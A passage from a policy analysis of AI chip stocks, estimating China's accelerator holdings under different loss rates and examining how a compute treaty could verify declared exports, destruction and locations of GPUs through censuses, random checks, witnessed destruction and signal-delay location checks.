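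The exporting government must notify the importing government and any governments along the route, and the shipment can't leave until they consent in writing. A movement document then accompanies the waste to the place of disposal. If an exporter skips these steps, the exporting country normally has 30 days to take the waste back or arrange proper disposal. Customs offices have had a separate code for electronic waste, 8549, since 2022, so scrap is easier to find in trade data than used servers.

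The EU bars exports of both kinds of electronic waste to countries outside an arrangement among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Eurlexa. Parties to the Basel Convention can't trade such waste with non-parties, including the United States, without a special agreement. In *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025*, the Recycled Materials Association expected the rules to significantly restrict American exports. American owners have bought most of the world's AI computing power, so many failed boards will start out in a country that has few places to send them as waste.

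Equipment sent for repair may avoid these controls, because the convention lets each country decide whether it is waste. Draft guidelines from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2019) recommend treating equipment as waste if it will be dismantled for spare parts, but normally not if it will be repaired and reused. A broken H100 could therefore need two governments' consent if the workshop plans to strip it for parts, but none if it plans to repair it for reuse.

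For a shipment to qualify as a repair shipment under the draft, the sender needs suitable packaging, a declaration that none of the countries involved considers the goods waste, and a contract with the workshop. The contract should require a feedback report on the work done and any hazardous waste left over. The accompanying form records the maker, quantity and, where available, year of production and identification number.

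Basel Action Network's *Let's Fix the Basel e-Waste Guidelines Once and for All* (2022) argues that this is a loophole, since an exporter only has to claim that a container of scrap is going to be repaired. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Join Statement* (2025), by contrast, industry associations warned that proposals to widen the definition of disposal could disrupt legitimate repair. According to the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related to the Amendment to Annex IV*, the parties amended the list of disposal operations in May 2025, with effect from 2030, but deferred some of the proposed operations. The guidelines on what counts as waste are still interim. Governments are due to consider a new version at their next conference, provisionally set for Panama City in April 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025).

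Repair paperwork could be more useful than waste paperwork for counting chips. Waste documents track a load all the way to disposal, but they normally measure it by weight. Suppose the Norwegian cloud company had sent its 30 failed boards to a workshop abroad, which repaired and returned 12 and scrapped 18. If the boards were shipped for repair with complete paperwork, the form could identify all 30, and the feedback report should describe what the workshop did with them. Waste documents for the same shipment might show only that a few dozen kilograms of circuit boards had left Norway.

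## A worked estimate for China

China has bought accelerators legally, smuggled them in and made its own. Export controls ended the legal sale of one model after another, so China's foreign chips fall into cohorts with fairly clear dates, which suits the stock equation. The most complete public estimate of the inflow is ChinaTalk's from 2026, at 2.8 million H100e with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

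| Where the chips came from | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases abroad | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

The last row covers chips outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, that Chinese companies use over the internet, so it should be left out of a count of chips in China. The biggest unknown in Southeast Asia is the size of a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Excluding the row leaves 1.82 million H100e delivered up to about the end of 2025.

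ChinaTalk acknowledges that it doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. In the stock equation, this means adding up arrivals and setting failures, retirements and exports to zero. Zero is probably about right for exports, since restricted chips have sold for much more in China than elsewhere, but failures and retirements need an estimate.

### Legal purchases by cohort

The estimate for the end of 2026 rests on these assumptions:

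- Each cohort has a single age, counted from roughly the middle of its sales period.
- Every chip sold to a Chinese company is in China and started work soon after the sale.
- At the low rate, 3% of chips leave service for good each year. This combines the earlier middle figure of 2% for breakdowns with 1% for retirements.
- At the high rate, 9% leave each year, of which 5% break down (the earlier upper limit) and owners retire 4%.
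- Under the fixed life, every chip works for exactly four years.

| Chip | Legal sales ended | Age in years | Chips bought | Left at 3% a year | Left at 9% a year | Left with a four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 5 | 198,000 | 170,000 | 123,000 | 0 |
| AMD MI250X | October 2022 | 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 3.5 | 121,000 | 109,000 | 87,000 | 121,000 |
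| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 3.5 | 116,000 | 105,000 | 84,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 2 | 1,495,000 | 1,407,000 | 1,238,000 | 1,495,000 |
| AMD MI308X | April 2025 | 2 | 33,000 | 31,000 | 27,000 | 33,000 |
| Total | | | 1,966,000 | 1,823,000 | 1,561,000 | 1,765,000 |

The totals come from unrounded figures. For the A100s, the low rate gives 198,000 × 0.97⁵ = 170,000.

The A100s are the only large cohort for which some assumptions leave no chips at all. The survival curve suggested earlier, with 2% breakdowns and an average of six years before retirement, would leave about 131,000, close to the result at 9%. But that curve describes owners who can easily buy something better, and in China the high price of used A100s is a reason to keep them running. A figure between 130,000 and 170,000 therefore seems reasonable.

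The number of A100s bought is also uncertain. ChinaTalk describes the 198,000 as two years of purchases, from the chip's release in 2020 to the first export controls. It takes its Nvidia figures from Epoch AI, whose data start in 2022, so A100s from 2020 and 2021 may be missing. Nvidia also sold the A100 worldwide, and China's share of those sales is hard to estimate. Chinese purchases of the A800, H800 and H20 are easier to estimate because Nvidia designed those chips for China.

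If chips lasted four years, fewer would be gone by the end of 2026 than if 9% were lost each year, but the A800s and H800s would go out of use during the following ten months. By the end of 2027, China would have lost 47% of the computing power it bought legally.

### Smuggled chips

If smuggled chips arrived evenly through each year, those from 2024 will be about two and a half years old on average at the end of 2026, and those from 2025 about one and a half. Some were second-hand A100s, which would be older, but these make up little of the computing power.

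Smuggled chips may fail permanently more often than others. Nvidia won't service them, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can keep large clusters of them running.

### Domestic chips

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic computing power. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C, using numbers from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which selects from outside analysts' estimates. For 2024, most analysts agreed on 400,000 to 450,000 of the 910B, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for both together may cover only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei had relied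 on processors imported from TSMC.

Converting to H100e adds another uncertainty. Huawei's published 8-bit speed for the 910B varies with the version, and there is no published figure for the 910C. You et al. assume that the 910C runs 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work, as most accelerators do. If it ran both at the same speed, its rating would halve and China's total would fall by about 250,000 H100e. Using the draft treaty's 16-bit definition would avoid this problem.

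The other Chinese manufacturers have sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but slower ones. ChinaTalk credits Alibaba's T-Head with 470,000, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 200,000, Cambricon with 170,000 and Hygon with 160,000. Including five smaller firms, the total is about 1.2 million chips but only 204,000 H100e. Some of the counts stop around June 2025, so they are probably too low.

These smaller makers also account for most of the difference between ChinaTalk's count and Epoch AI's. By Epoch AI's figures, China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal purchases and domestic production, compared with ChinaTalk's 1.37 million. Epoch AI's category for China covers Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips.

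### The total in computing power

The next table applies the same loss rates to every group, in thousands of H100e.

| Group | Age in years | Acquired | Left at 3% a year | Left at 9% a year | Left with a four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and MI250X | 5 | 63 | 54 | 39 | 0 |
| A800 | 3.5 | 38 | 34 | 27 | 38 |
| H800 | 3.5 | 116 | 105 | 84 | 116 |
| H20 and MI308X | 2 | 245 | 231 | 203 | 245 |
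| Smuggled in 2024 | 2.5 | 140 | 130 | 111 | 140 |
| Smuggled in 2025 | 1.5 | 312 | 298 | 271 | 312 |
| Huawei 910B | 2 | 202 | 190 | 167 | 202 |
| Huawei 910C | 1.5 | 499 | 477 | 433 | 499 |
| Other Chinese chips | 2 | 204 | 192 | 169 | 204 |
| Total | | 1,819 | 1,710 | 1,504 | 1,756 |

The low rate is the best starting point. It leaves 1.71 million H100e, and the earlier survival curve gives almost the same total, 1.72 million, because most of the chips are too young for retirement to change the total much.

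Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their medians, to show which input matters most. The annual loss is 3% unless the row changes it.

| Input | Lowest total, millions of H100e | Highest total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, across ChinaTalk's interval | 1.47 | 2.55 | 1.09 |
| Domestic output, across ChinaTalk's interval | 1.38 | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| Losses, from 9% a year to none | 1.50 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
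| Legal purchases, across ChinaTalk's interval | 1.65 | 1.81 | 0.16 |

Smuggling affects the total more than three times as much as failures and retirements do. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e raises the total from 1.71 to 1.91 million. The total ranges from 1.56 to 2.80 million across Epoch AI's 90% interval.

### Why the ranking is different in chips

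When counted in chips instead of computing power, losses are slightly larger than the uncertainty in smuggling. ChinaTalk's legal and domestic figures cover 4.4 million chips. For smuggling, Epoch AI adds the CNAS estimate for 2024 to ChinaTalk's for 2025 and gets 378,000 chips, with an interval of 191,000 to about a million. Losses of 9% a year would remove about 860,000 chips from the whole stock, compared with the interval's width of about 820,000.

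Smugglers choose fast chips, so by these estimates the average smuggled chip is worth about 1.2 H100 equivalents (H100e), against 0.37 for a domestic chip and 0.24 for one bought legally. Losing 100,000 H20s noticeably reduces the chip count but removes only about 15,000 H100e of computing power. The H20 makes up 76% of the legally bought chips but 48% of their computing power, while the H800 makes up 6% of the chips and 25% of the power.

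H100e also understates what the H20 can do. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models for users. A stock with many H20s can therefore serve more customers than its H100e total implies, although it would be slow at training. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* warns that a single aggregate figure is an incomplete measure.

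### Deliveries in 2026

A total for the end of 2026 must also include the chips delivered during the year. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the market research firm IDC of shipments in China from January to June. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, or 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%. T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. These figures imply total shipments of about two million chips in six months.

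The Huawei figure is usable, but its value in H100e depends on the model, from 190,000 if all the chips were 910Bs to 440,000 if all were 910Cs. Epoch AI lists one version of the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, at 2 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic. If its 8-bit speed is half that, it rates about 0.5 H100e, which would put Huawei's shipments at 290,000. The other four companies add about 67,000 at ChinaTalk's ratings for older models. Domestic manufacturers therefore delivered between 260,000 and 510,000 H100e in half a year. That is probably more than all the chips that have left service in China since 2020, assuming a 3% loss rate.

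IDC didn't specify which products made up Nvidia's 678,000 chips or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The chips would add about 100,000 H100e if all were as slow as the H20, or 1.7 million if all were B200s. B200s bought through official channels can't make up most of the total, since 678,000 of them would cost more than $20 billion, and Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China was $4.6 billion in the quarter to April. Few can be H200s either, because Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue from them*, reported the first shipments only in late August.

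IDC's figure also seems to cover more than ChinaTalk's cohorts do. It was 44% lower than a year earlier, which implies about 1.2 million Nvidia chips in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's accounts suggest it sold at most 460,000 H20s in the quarter to April 2025, just before the United States restricted them. IDC may have included other products or some smuggled hardware, or counted chips when server makers delivered the finished machines. Adding its Nvidia figure to the other rows could count some chips twice, so it is better to leave it out.

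For the H200, Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October set a rough ceiling of 80,000 chips (80,000 H100e). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) adds that small quantities came in through intermediaries. It cites a report in The Information that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

With domestic output from the first half of the year and these H200s, China would have between 2.0 and 2.3 million H100e, using ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling up to 2025. This range leaves out domestic production since July, any smuggling in 2026 and whatever IDC counted for Nvidia, so the real total is probably higher.

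Orders could change the chip count much more. According to AsiaOne, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with American export rules. If Nvidia delivered them all and analysts counted them as AI accelerators, China's total would rise by more than 60%.

### Chips in service and existing stock

At a 3% loss rate, about 109,000 H100e of the chips acquired by the end of 2025 are out of service, but nobody knows how many of these still exist. The existing stock from those years is between 1.71 million H100e, if owners destroyed all the out-of-service chips, and 1.82 million, if they kept them all. The true figure is probably closer to 1.82 million, because the workshops in Shenzhen give owners a reason to keep broken boards.

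The chips stored in Hong Kong warehouses affect this estimate more than all the chips retired or broken on the mainland. If the warehouses hold 600,000 H200s, as Reuters reported, they contain a third as much computing power as China had acquired by the end of 2025, and none of it is in service.

Chips in underused data centers still count as in service if they have power. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* reports that China had too much capacity in 2024, after many companies that had rushed to build large models the year before stopped training new ones. Demand for running finished models was growing, but not fast enough to use the spare capacity. The article also describes "fake" and "pseudo" 10,000-GPU clusters, so an announced data center is poor evidence that its chips exist or are working.

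That surplus seems to have disappeared by 2026. At the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. At over $100,000 per chip, few owners would choose to leave one unused, but a lack of power, missing parts or an unfinished building could still keep some out of service.

### An estimate from the work that chips do

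ChinaTalk also published a demand-side estimate of how many chips are needed for the work that Chinese AI does. The result was 2.8 million H100e, close to the supply-side total, which the author saw only after finishing the calculation.

Inference is the largest part of the workload. Serving all of China's AI applications would take 237,000 H100 equivalents running nonstop. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, recommendation systems for 30,000, and miscellaneous uses, including surveillance and the military, for another 45,000. The author is least confident in this last figure. About 300 million casual users together need only around 1,000.

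Inference chips are not busy all the time, so dividing by an assumed utilization rate of 55% raises the number needed to 431,000 H100e. Training takes an estimated 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, and the work needs 128,000 H100e. Inference and training together therefore need at least about 558,000 H100e.

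The author assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are in use at a given moment, because others are in transit, in new clusters, in reserve or between training runs. The last step therefore divides 558,000 by 20%, which gives about 2.8 million. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

That step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already include inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. If 20% is the share of chips at work, the figure to divide is the number at work. That is 237,000 for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year):

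(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million H100e

With utilization of 10–30%, the range is 0.9 to 2.7 million. It still overlaps with the supply-side interval, but the medians no longer match closely. The original match was already weak support for the supply-side count, because the author could have chosen any rate between 10% and 30%, which would have given totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

The demand-side total should be compared with the full supply-side figure of 2.8 million H100e, not the 1.82 million inside China, because Chinese companies do some of this work on rented chips abroad. The calculation includes no failures or retirements, so it can't help to choose between the 3% and 9% loss rates.

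### China's official figure

China's AI computing capacity had reached 1,590,000 petaflops by the end of 2025, according to a speech on the website of the country's National Data Administration, quoted in a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's supply-side article.

Converting the official total to H100s depends on its numerical precision, which is not stated. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.98 in 8-bit. The total therefore equals 1.6 million H100s if it uses 16-bit speeds, or 0.8 million if 8-bit. Chipmakers also advertise double the speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zero. If officials added up those speeds, the 16-bit result would also fall to 0.8 million.

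The 16-bit reading, about 1.6 million H100e, fits ChinaTalk's count well. It lies between the total for legal and domestic chips, 1.37 million, and the total with smuggled chips, 1.82 million. The reading exceeds the lower total by about 240,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk's interval for domestic output alone is more than twice that wide, so the difference is not a reliable estimate of the smuggled chips in the official statistics.

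A government total could also be higher or lower than ChinaTalk's because the two count different things. The government total may include older or slower chips that ChinaTalk left out, such as the V100. It may leave out military computers or private clusters whose owners didn't report them. It may also count planned capacity as if it were running. Under a treaty, inspectors would need the total broken down by model, number and site before they could compare it with sales records.

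### Countries whose totals must fall

Smuggled chips added to China's total have to be subtracted from another total. The table splits Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e according to investigators' allegations. The split is approximate because Epoch AI discounts some of those allegations before adding an estimate for undetected smuggling.

| Chips | H100e | Owner whose total falls | Country whose total falls |
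|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro case | 141,000 | The company that passed the servers on | Wherever that company received them |
| Megaspeed, if the allegation is true | 111,000 | Megaspeed | Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Hao Global | 2,000 | Hao Global | United States |
| Nine smaller cases | 28,000 | Various first buyers | Various |
| Undetected smuggling | 378,000 | Unknown | Unknown |

In an ownership database, most of the subtraction probably belongs under Epoch AI's "Other" category, which includes the smaller cloud companies.

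A table of locations is harder to correct, since more than half of the smuggled computing power has no known route. It is safer to subtract this part from a single line for the rest of the world, which would fall by only about 2%. Dividing it among countries in proportion to the known cases would probably take too much from Malaysia and Indonesia, because investigators have paid particular attention to Southeast Asia, and the error for one country could be large. At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, Malaysia's GPU imports in the first four months of 2025 would number about 190,000, so even the 50,000 missing chips are a large share of them.

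If China's total includes rented capacity, some chips could be counted twice. Alibaba has been a customer of Megaspeed, so the chips that ChinaTalk counts as rented capacity in Southeast Asia could include some of the 50,000 that Epoch AI treats as possibly smuggled in its model.

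## Checking declared resales and retirements

Suppose a treaty required the Chinese government to declare how many of the accelerators acquired by the end of 2025 the country still had. Other governments couldn't reject any total from 1.47 to 2.55 million H100e using shipment records alone. Inspectors could count the chips in China's data centers, but the government would also be claiming that owners had sold other chips abroad or destroyed them.

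### The balance

A verifier would rearrange the equation for the existing stock:

unexplained difference = opening stock + acquisitions − exports − destroyed chips − physical count

Acquisitions include new chips, used imports and domestic production, and the physical count includes retired and broken chips. A positive difference means chips are missing, and a negative one suggests someone acquired chips without declaring them.

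In this invented example, a government hides 5,000 chips by overstating both exports and destruction.

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Acquired during the year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Exported | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Destroyed | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Should remain | 110,000 | 115,000 |
| Counted by inspectors | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| Unexplained difference | 0 | 5,000 |

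The declared figures balance. If the hidden chips were H100s running at full speed, they could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit, in just over two days.

After the first year, the opening stock is the previous year's physical count. In the first year there is no earlier count, so the verifier has to start from cumulative shipments without knowing exactly how many of those chips have since failed, been resold or been smuggled. The first balance is therefore the least reliable, and every later balance will also omit any chips it misses.

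### Why deductions need evidence

A company normally gains little by pretending to have scrapped a working chip. Under a treaty, a government that wanted secret computing power would have much more reason to do so, because each chip it falsely declared scrapped would no longer be monitored.

Average failure rates can't show whether a government has overstated its losses. In a country with a million H100s, a permanent loss of 2% a year is 20,000 chips and a loss of 5% is 50,000. The published evidence is too limited to rule out either rate. A government that lost 2% and claimed 5% could hide 30,000 chips in one year, enough to complete a forbidden training run in about nine hours.

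Foreign sales are easier to check than destruction because the buyer's government should report acquiring chips with the same serial numbers. This check works only if the buyer's country has joined the agreement and its government is honest. A destroyed chip has no buyer whose government could confirm the declaration, and a commercial destruction certificate comes from a firm that the owner pays.

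The safest rule is to presume that a country still has any chip whose departure it can't document. Nuclear non-proliferation offers a precedent: inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The rule would sometimes penalize honest governments, which may not know about smuggled chips or have records of boards scrapped years ago. An agreement could allow for this by accepting weaker evidence for chips that left before it took effect, but a government could also use any such allowance to support a false claim.

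### The nuclear comparison

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses almost the same balance. It calls the result "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end.

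In plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid, MUF is rarely zero, because some material sticks to the equipment and every measurement has an error. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with the expected error. Two missing kilograms mean little if the measurements are uncertain by two kilograms, but a lot if they are uncertain by 0.2. Complete fuel assemblies are more like accelerators, since inspectors can count them and each has its own number, so someone has to explain where a missing one went.

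A physical count of chips has no comparable measurement error, but the records behind the opening stock may be badly wrong. Suppose the Chinese government declared 1.5 million H100e, while ChinaTalk estimates that 1.82 million had reached the country by the end of 2025. Losses of 9% a year would explain the entire gap of 320,000 if owners had destroyed the lost chips. A smuggling total at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range would explain about 260,000 of it, and so would a hidden data center holding that many.

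Under the IAEA's standard agreements, the agency decides when nuclear material has become practically irrecoverable and can be removed from the accounts. An equivalent rule for chips would let inspectors, rather than owners, decide when a board counts as destroyed.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on routine inspections of individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider a broad range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities. Inspectors checking a chip balance can likewise confirm every number at the known sites and still miss an undisclosed one.

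### Could a million chips be unaccounted for?

*How to Catch a GPU* gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Using Epoch AI's data, it finds that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million are in Epoch AI's category for China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper argues that researchers could probably trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for.

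The paper calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI puts all the computing power ever sold at about 20 million H100e, and China's legal purchases and domestic production at about 1.2 million, close to the paper's 1.12 million. In actual chips, China's legal purchases and Huawei's output alone come to about 3.2 million. The difference matters to an inspector because a million H100e could be 400,000 B200s or more than 3 million A100s.

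The estimate also assumes that the first owners still have their chips and that none have been retired or destroyed. If 2% of the traced computing power has failed for good and owners have sold another 2%, about 630,000 H100e are no longer in use by the companies on the list. A verifier would have to account for these as well as the original million. But some of the untraced chips have surely failed too, so the computing power that could be running in secret may be smaller than the paper suggests.

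The million is the paper's judgment about how much of the 4.5 million further research could trace, not a figure calculated from the data. Without that judgment, the upper limit is 4.5 million, even if every traced chip is still with its first owner.

Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location either. The data centers Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total, about 3 million H100e, though it looked only for large ones. A government could also order a well-known company to use its chips for a secret project. Those chips would be among the 15.7 million, so the estimate would give no upper bound on the project's size.

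### Ways to support a declaration

The table compares several measures for a country with a million H100s. Except for location checks, the costs are rough estimates.

| Measure | Main cost | Chips it covers | Chips it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory logs and regular reports | Low, since operators already keep asset registers | Those at reporting sites | Those at other sites |
| Resale notices | Paperwork for each sale | Those sold openly after the rule starts | Those sold informally or earlier |
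| Census | About 1,300 days' work for a two-person team | Those that owners declare | Those that owners hide |
| Random physical checks | 59 or more checks for each list | Any chip on the list | Those on no list |
| Purchase and witnessed destruction | About $190 million a year for 20,000 broken H100s | Boards that break after the scheme starts | Boards scrapped earlier |
| Location checks by signal delay | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | Those that are running and connected | Those in storage, in transit or broken |

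BIS, the US export-control agency, approves a small group of foreign operators in advance to receive controlled chips. These operators, called Data Center Validated End Users, must already keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months, Avellar and Grunewald note. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules don't require such logs.

Comparing two successive logs would show exactly which chips had left a site, but the operator would still have to prove what happened to them. Six months between reports is also long enough for 62 H100s to complete a forbidden run. The draft treaty's 90-day updates would shorten the gap, but larger clusters could still finish in much less than 90 days.

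Resale notices would record changes between reports. Ideally, the seller and buyer would each send the authorities the same list of serial numbers, so that a false sale would leave one list without a match. Dealers who split servers and mix their stock would have to track every board, which many may not do now. If neither side reported a sale, the register would keep showing the chip at its old address until someone checked in person.

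Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chip owners that BIS could use to compare reports and spot patterns of diversion. They want it to include re-exports from third countries, but doubt that all the governments and dealers involved would cooperate. An international agreement would make it easier to demand cooperation, at least from its members.

### A census of existing chips

Resale notices are of little use without a reliable starting list of chips and their owners. A census would provide one by requiring every owner to report its chips by serial number and having inspectors count them.

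Counting declared chips is manageable. A million chips in eight-GPU servers would fill 125,000 servers. If a two-person team needed five minutes per server, the count would take about 10,400 team-hours. Thirteen teams working eight hours a day could finish in 100 days, within the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for registration. Travel and access to secure sites would add to the work, but its cost would be trivial compared with the value of the hardware, which is more than $20 billion.

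Finding undeclared chips is much harder. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites, and would use intelligence agencies, power records, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to search for violations. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, how well such a search works depends heavily on the size of the site:

- **10,000 H100e:** The site draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.
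- **1,000 H100e:** The cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket.
- **100 H100e:** The whole site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

These descriptions assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. The paper can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. According to the paper, the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis using public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

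A government that falsely reported 50,000 scrapped boards would probably need help from technicians, warehouse staff and recyclers, who may reveal what satellites can't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes interviews and whistleblower programs as relatively simple to set up, but their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The census would also work better if owners of smuggled chips could declare them without losing them.

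### How many random checks are enough?

Inspectors don't have to see every chip to catch a large deception. Suppose that a government lists chips it has sold abroad, and 5% of the entries are false. A random entry has a 95% chance of being genuine, so for n checks

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance first exceeds 95% at 59 checks. The same calculation gives the number of checks needed for other shares. The last column assumes that every false entry hides an H100 that can run at full speed.

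| False entries | Number in a list of 1 million | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time the hidden chips need for a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 3 hours |
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 27 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 11 days |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 30,000 | 16 weeks |

Fifty-nine checks take little effort, but in a large country they could easily miss enough chips for a forbidden run. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list unless the list is short. For a list of 100 chips with five false entries, 45 checks are enough.

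The calculation also depends on several assumptions that a government with something to hide would have reason to undermine:

- **Complete access:** Inspectors can check any item on the list, and a refusal counts as a failed check.
- **Random choice:** The inspectors choose the items, and nobody can predict or influence their choice.
- **No late changes:** The government can't correct the list or move chips after learning which items the inspectors have chosen.
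- **Reliable checks:** An inspector always recognizes a false item. If inspectors recognized only half of them, they would need 119 checks instead of 59.
- **Independent items:** Eight boards in one server are likely to be all genuine or all false, so checking all eight is little better than checking one.

Inspectors should sample from the manufacturer's shipment records, which include chips that the government says have been sold or destroyed. If they sample only from the chips that the government says it still has, they will never select one that it has left out. They could inspect the chips it reports keeping at its own sites and those reported sold at the buyer's site. For chips reported destroyed, they could only examine the evidence of destruction.

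If honest mistakes from lost paperwork or warranty replacements make 1% of the entries wrong, 59 checks have a 45% chance of finding at least one error. A single error should therefore lead to a larger sample and an investigation before any accusation.

### Inspecting or recalling the chosen chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but costly and intrusive. They cite a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors alleged that people in the Super Micro case had shown inspectors replica servers. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to charges including conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The company's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

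A printed serial number is therefore weak evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using it as a quick first check, then confirming the chip's identity by turning it on and having it respond with a secret key stored in the hardware. The second check doesn't work on a board that no longer starts.

BIS could order an owner to send in chips chosen at random by serial number, instead of visiting the owner. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it harder to bring a chip back from another country in time. BIS could lend the owner replacements while it examined the originals.

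Return requests would disrupt operators little. Avellar and Grunewald calculate from the Delta data that operators already replace about 0.45% of boards a year, or 4,500 in a stock of a million. Even 299 return requests would add only 7% to that. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. An agreement between rival powers would probably need a neutral office, since the Chinese government is unlikely to accept deliveries of its chips to an American embassy.

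### Buying and destroying broken boards

Destruction is the hardest deduction from a declared stock to check afterward, so the best time to collect evidence is before the board is shredded. A government could buy broken boards, keep them in sealed storage and have foreign inspectors watch their destruction in batches. The inspectors would record each serial number, check that the processor was still on the board and sign a joint record. The boards would stay in the declared stock until that record was signed.

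Owners would sell broken boards to the government only if it paid at least as much as repair shops and parts dealers. Suppose an attempt to repair a broken H100 costs $2,800 and has a 50% chance of working, and a working H100 sells for $24,500. The broken board is then worth about $9,450 on average to a repair shop. At that price, buying 20,000 broken boards a year would cost about $190 million. Boards with no chance of repair should cost much less.

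The price would have to depend on the model. If the government paid $9,450 for every broken accelerator, the owner of a working A100 worth $1,900 could make money by breaking it. The scheme would also cost more in China, where a shortage makes repairs more valuable, and Chinese officials might not want to destroy chips that a workshop could repair.

Inspectors might also struggle to tell whether a dead processor is the one in the records. They would need help from the manufacturer or from technicians who know the product well. Inspectors can't use witnessed destruction to verify claims about boards scrapped before the scheme began.

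### Location checks and American legislation

Chips can also be used to help confirm their own declared location. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Since signals can't travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. A simple prototype has worked on H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald, so software updates might add this check to some of the chips already sold. Nvidia's version will reportedly start with Blackwell. People could interfere with the timing, which is one reason to combine these checks with physical ones.

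Location checks are better at confirming that a chip is still present than at confirming that it has been scrapped. A response is useful evidence that the chip is still running in the right country, but a chip that doesn't respond could be broken, in storage, disconnected or destroyed.

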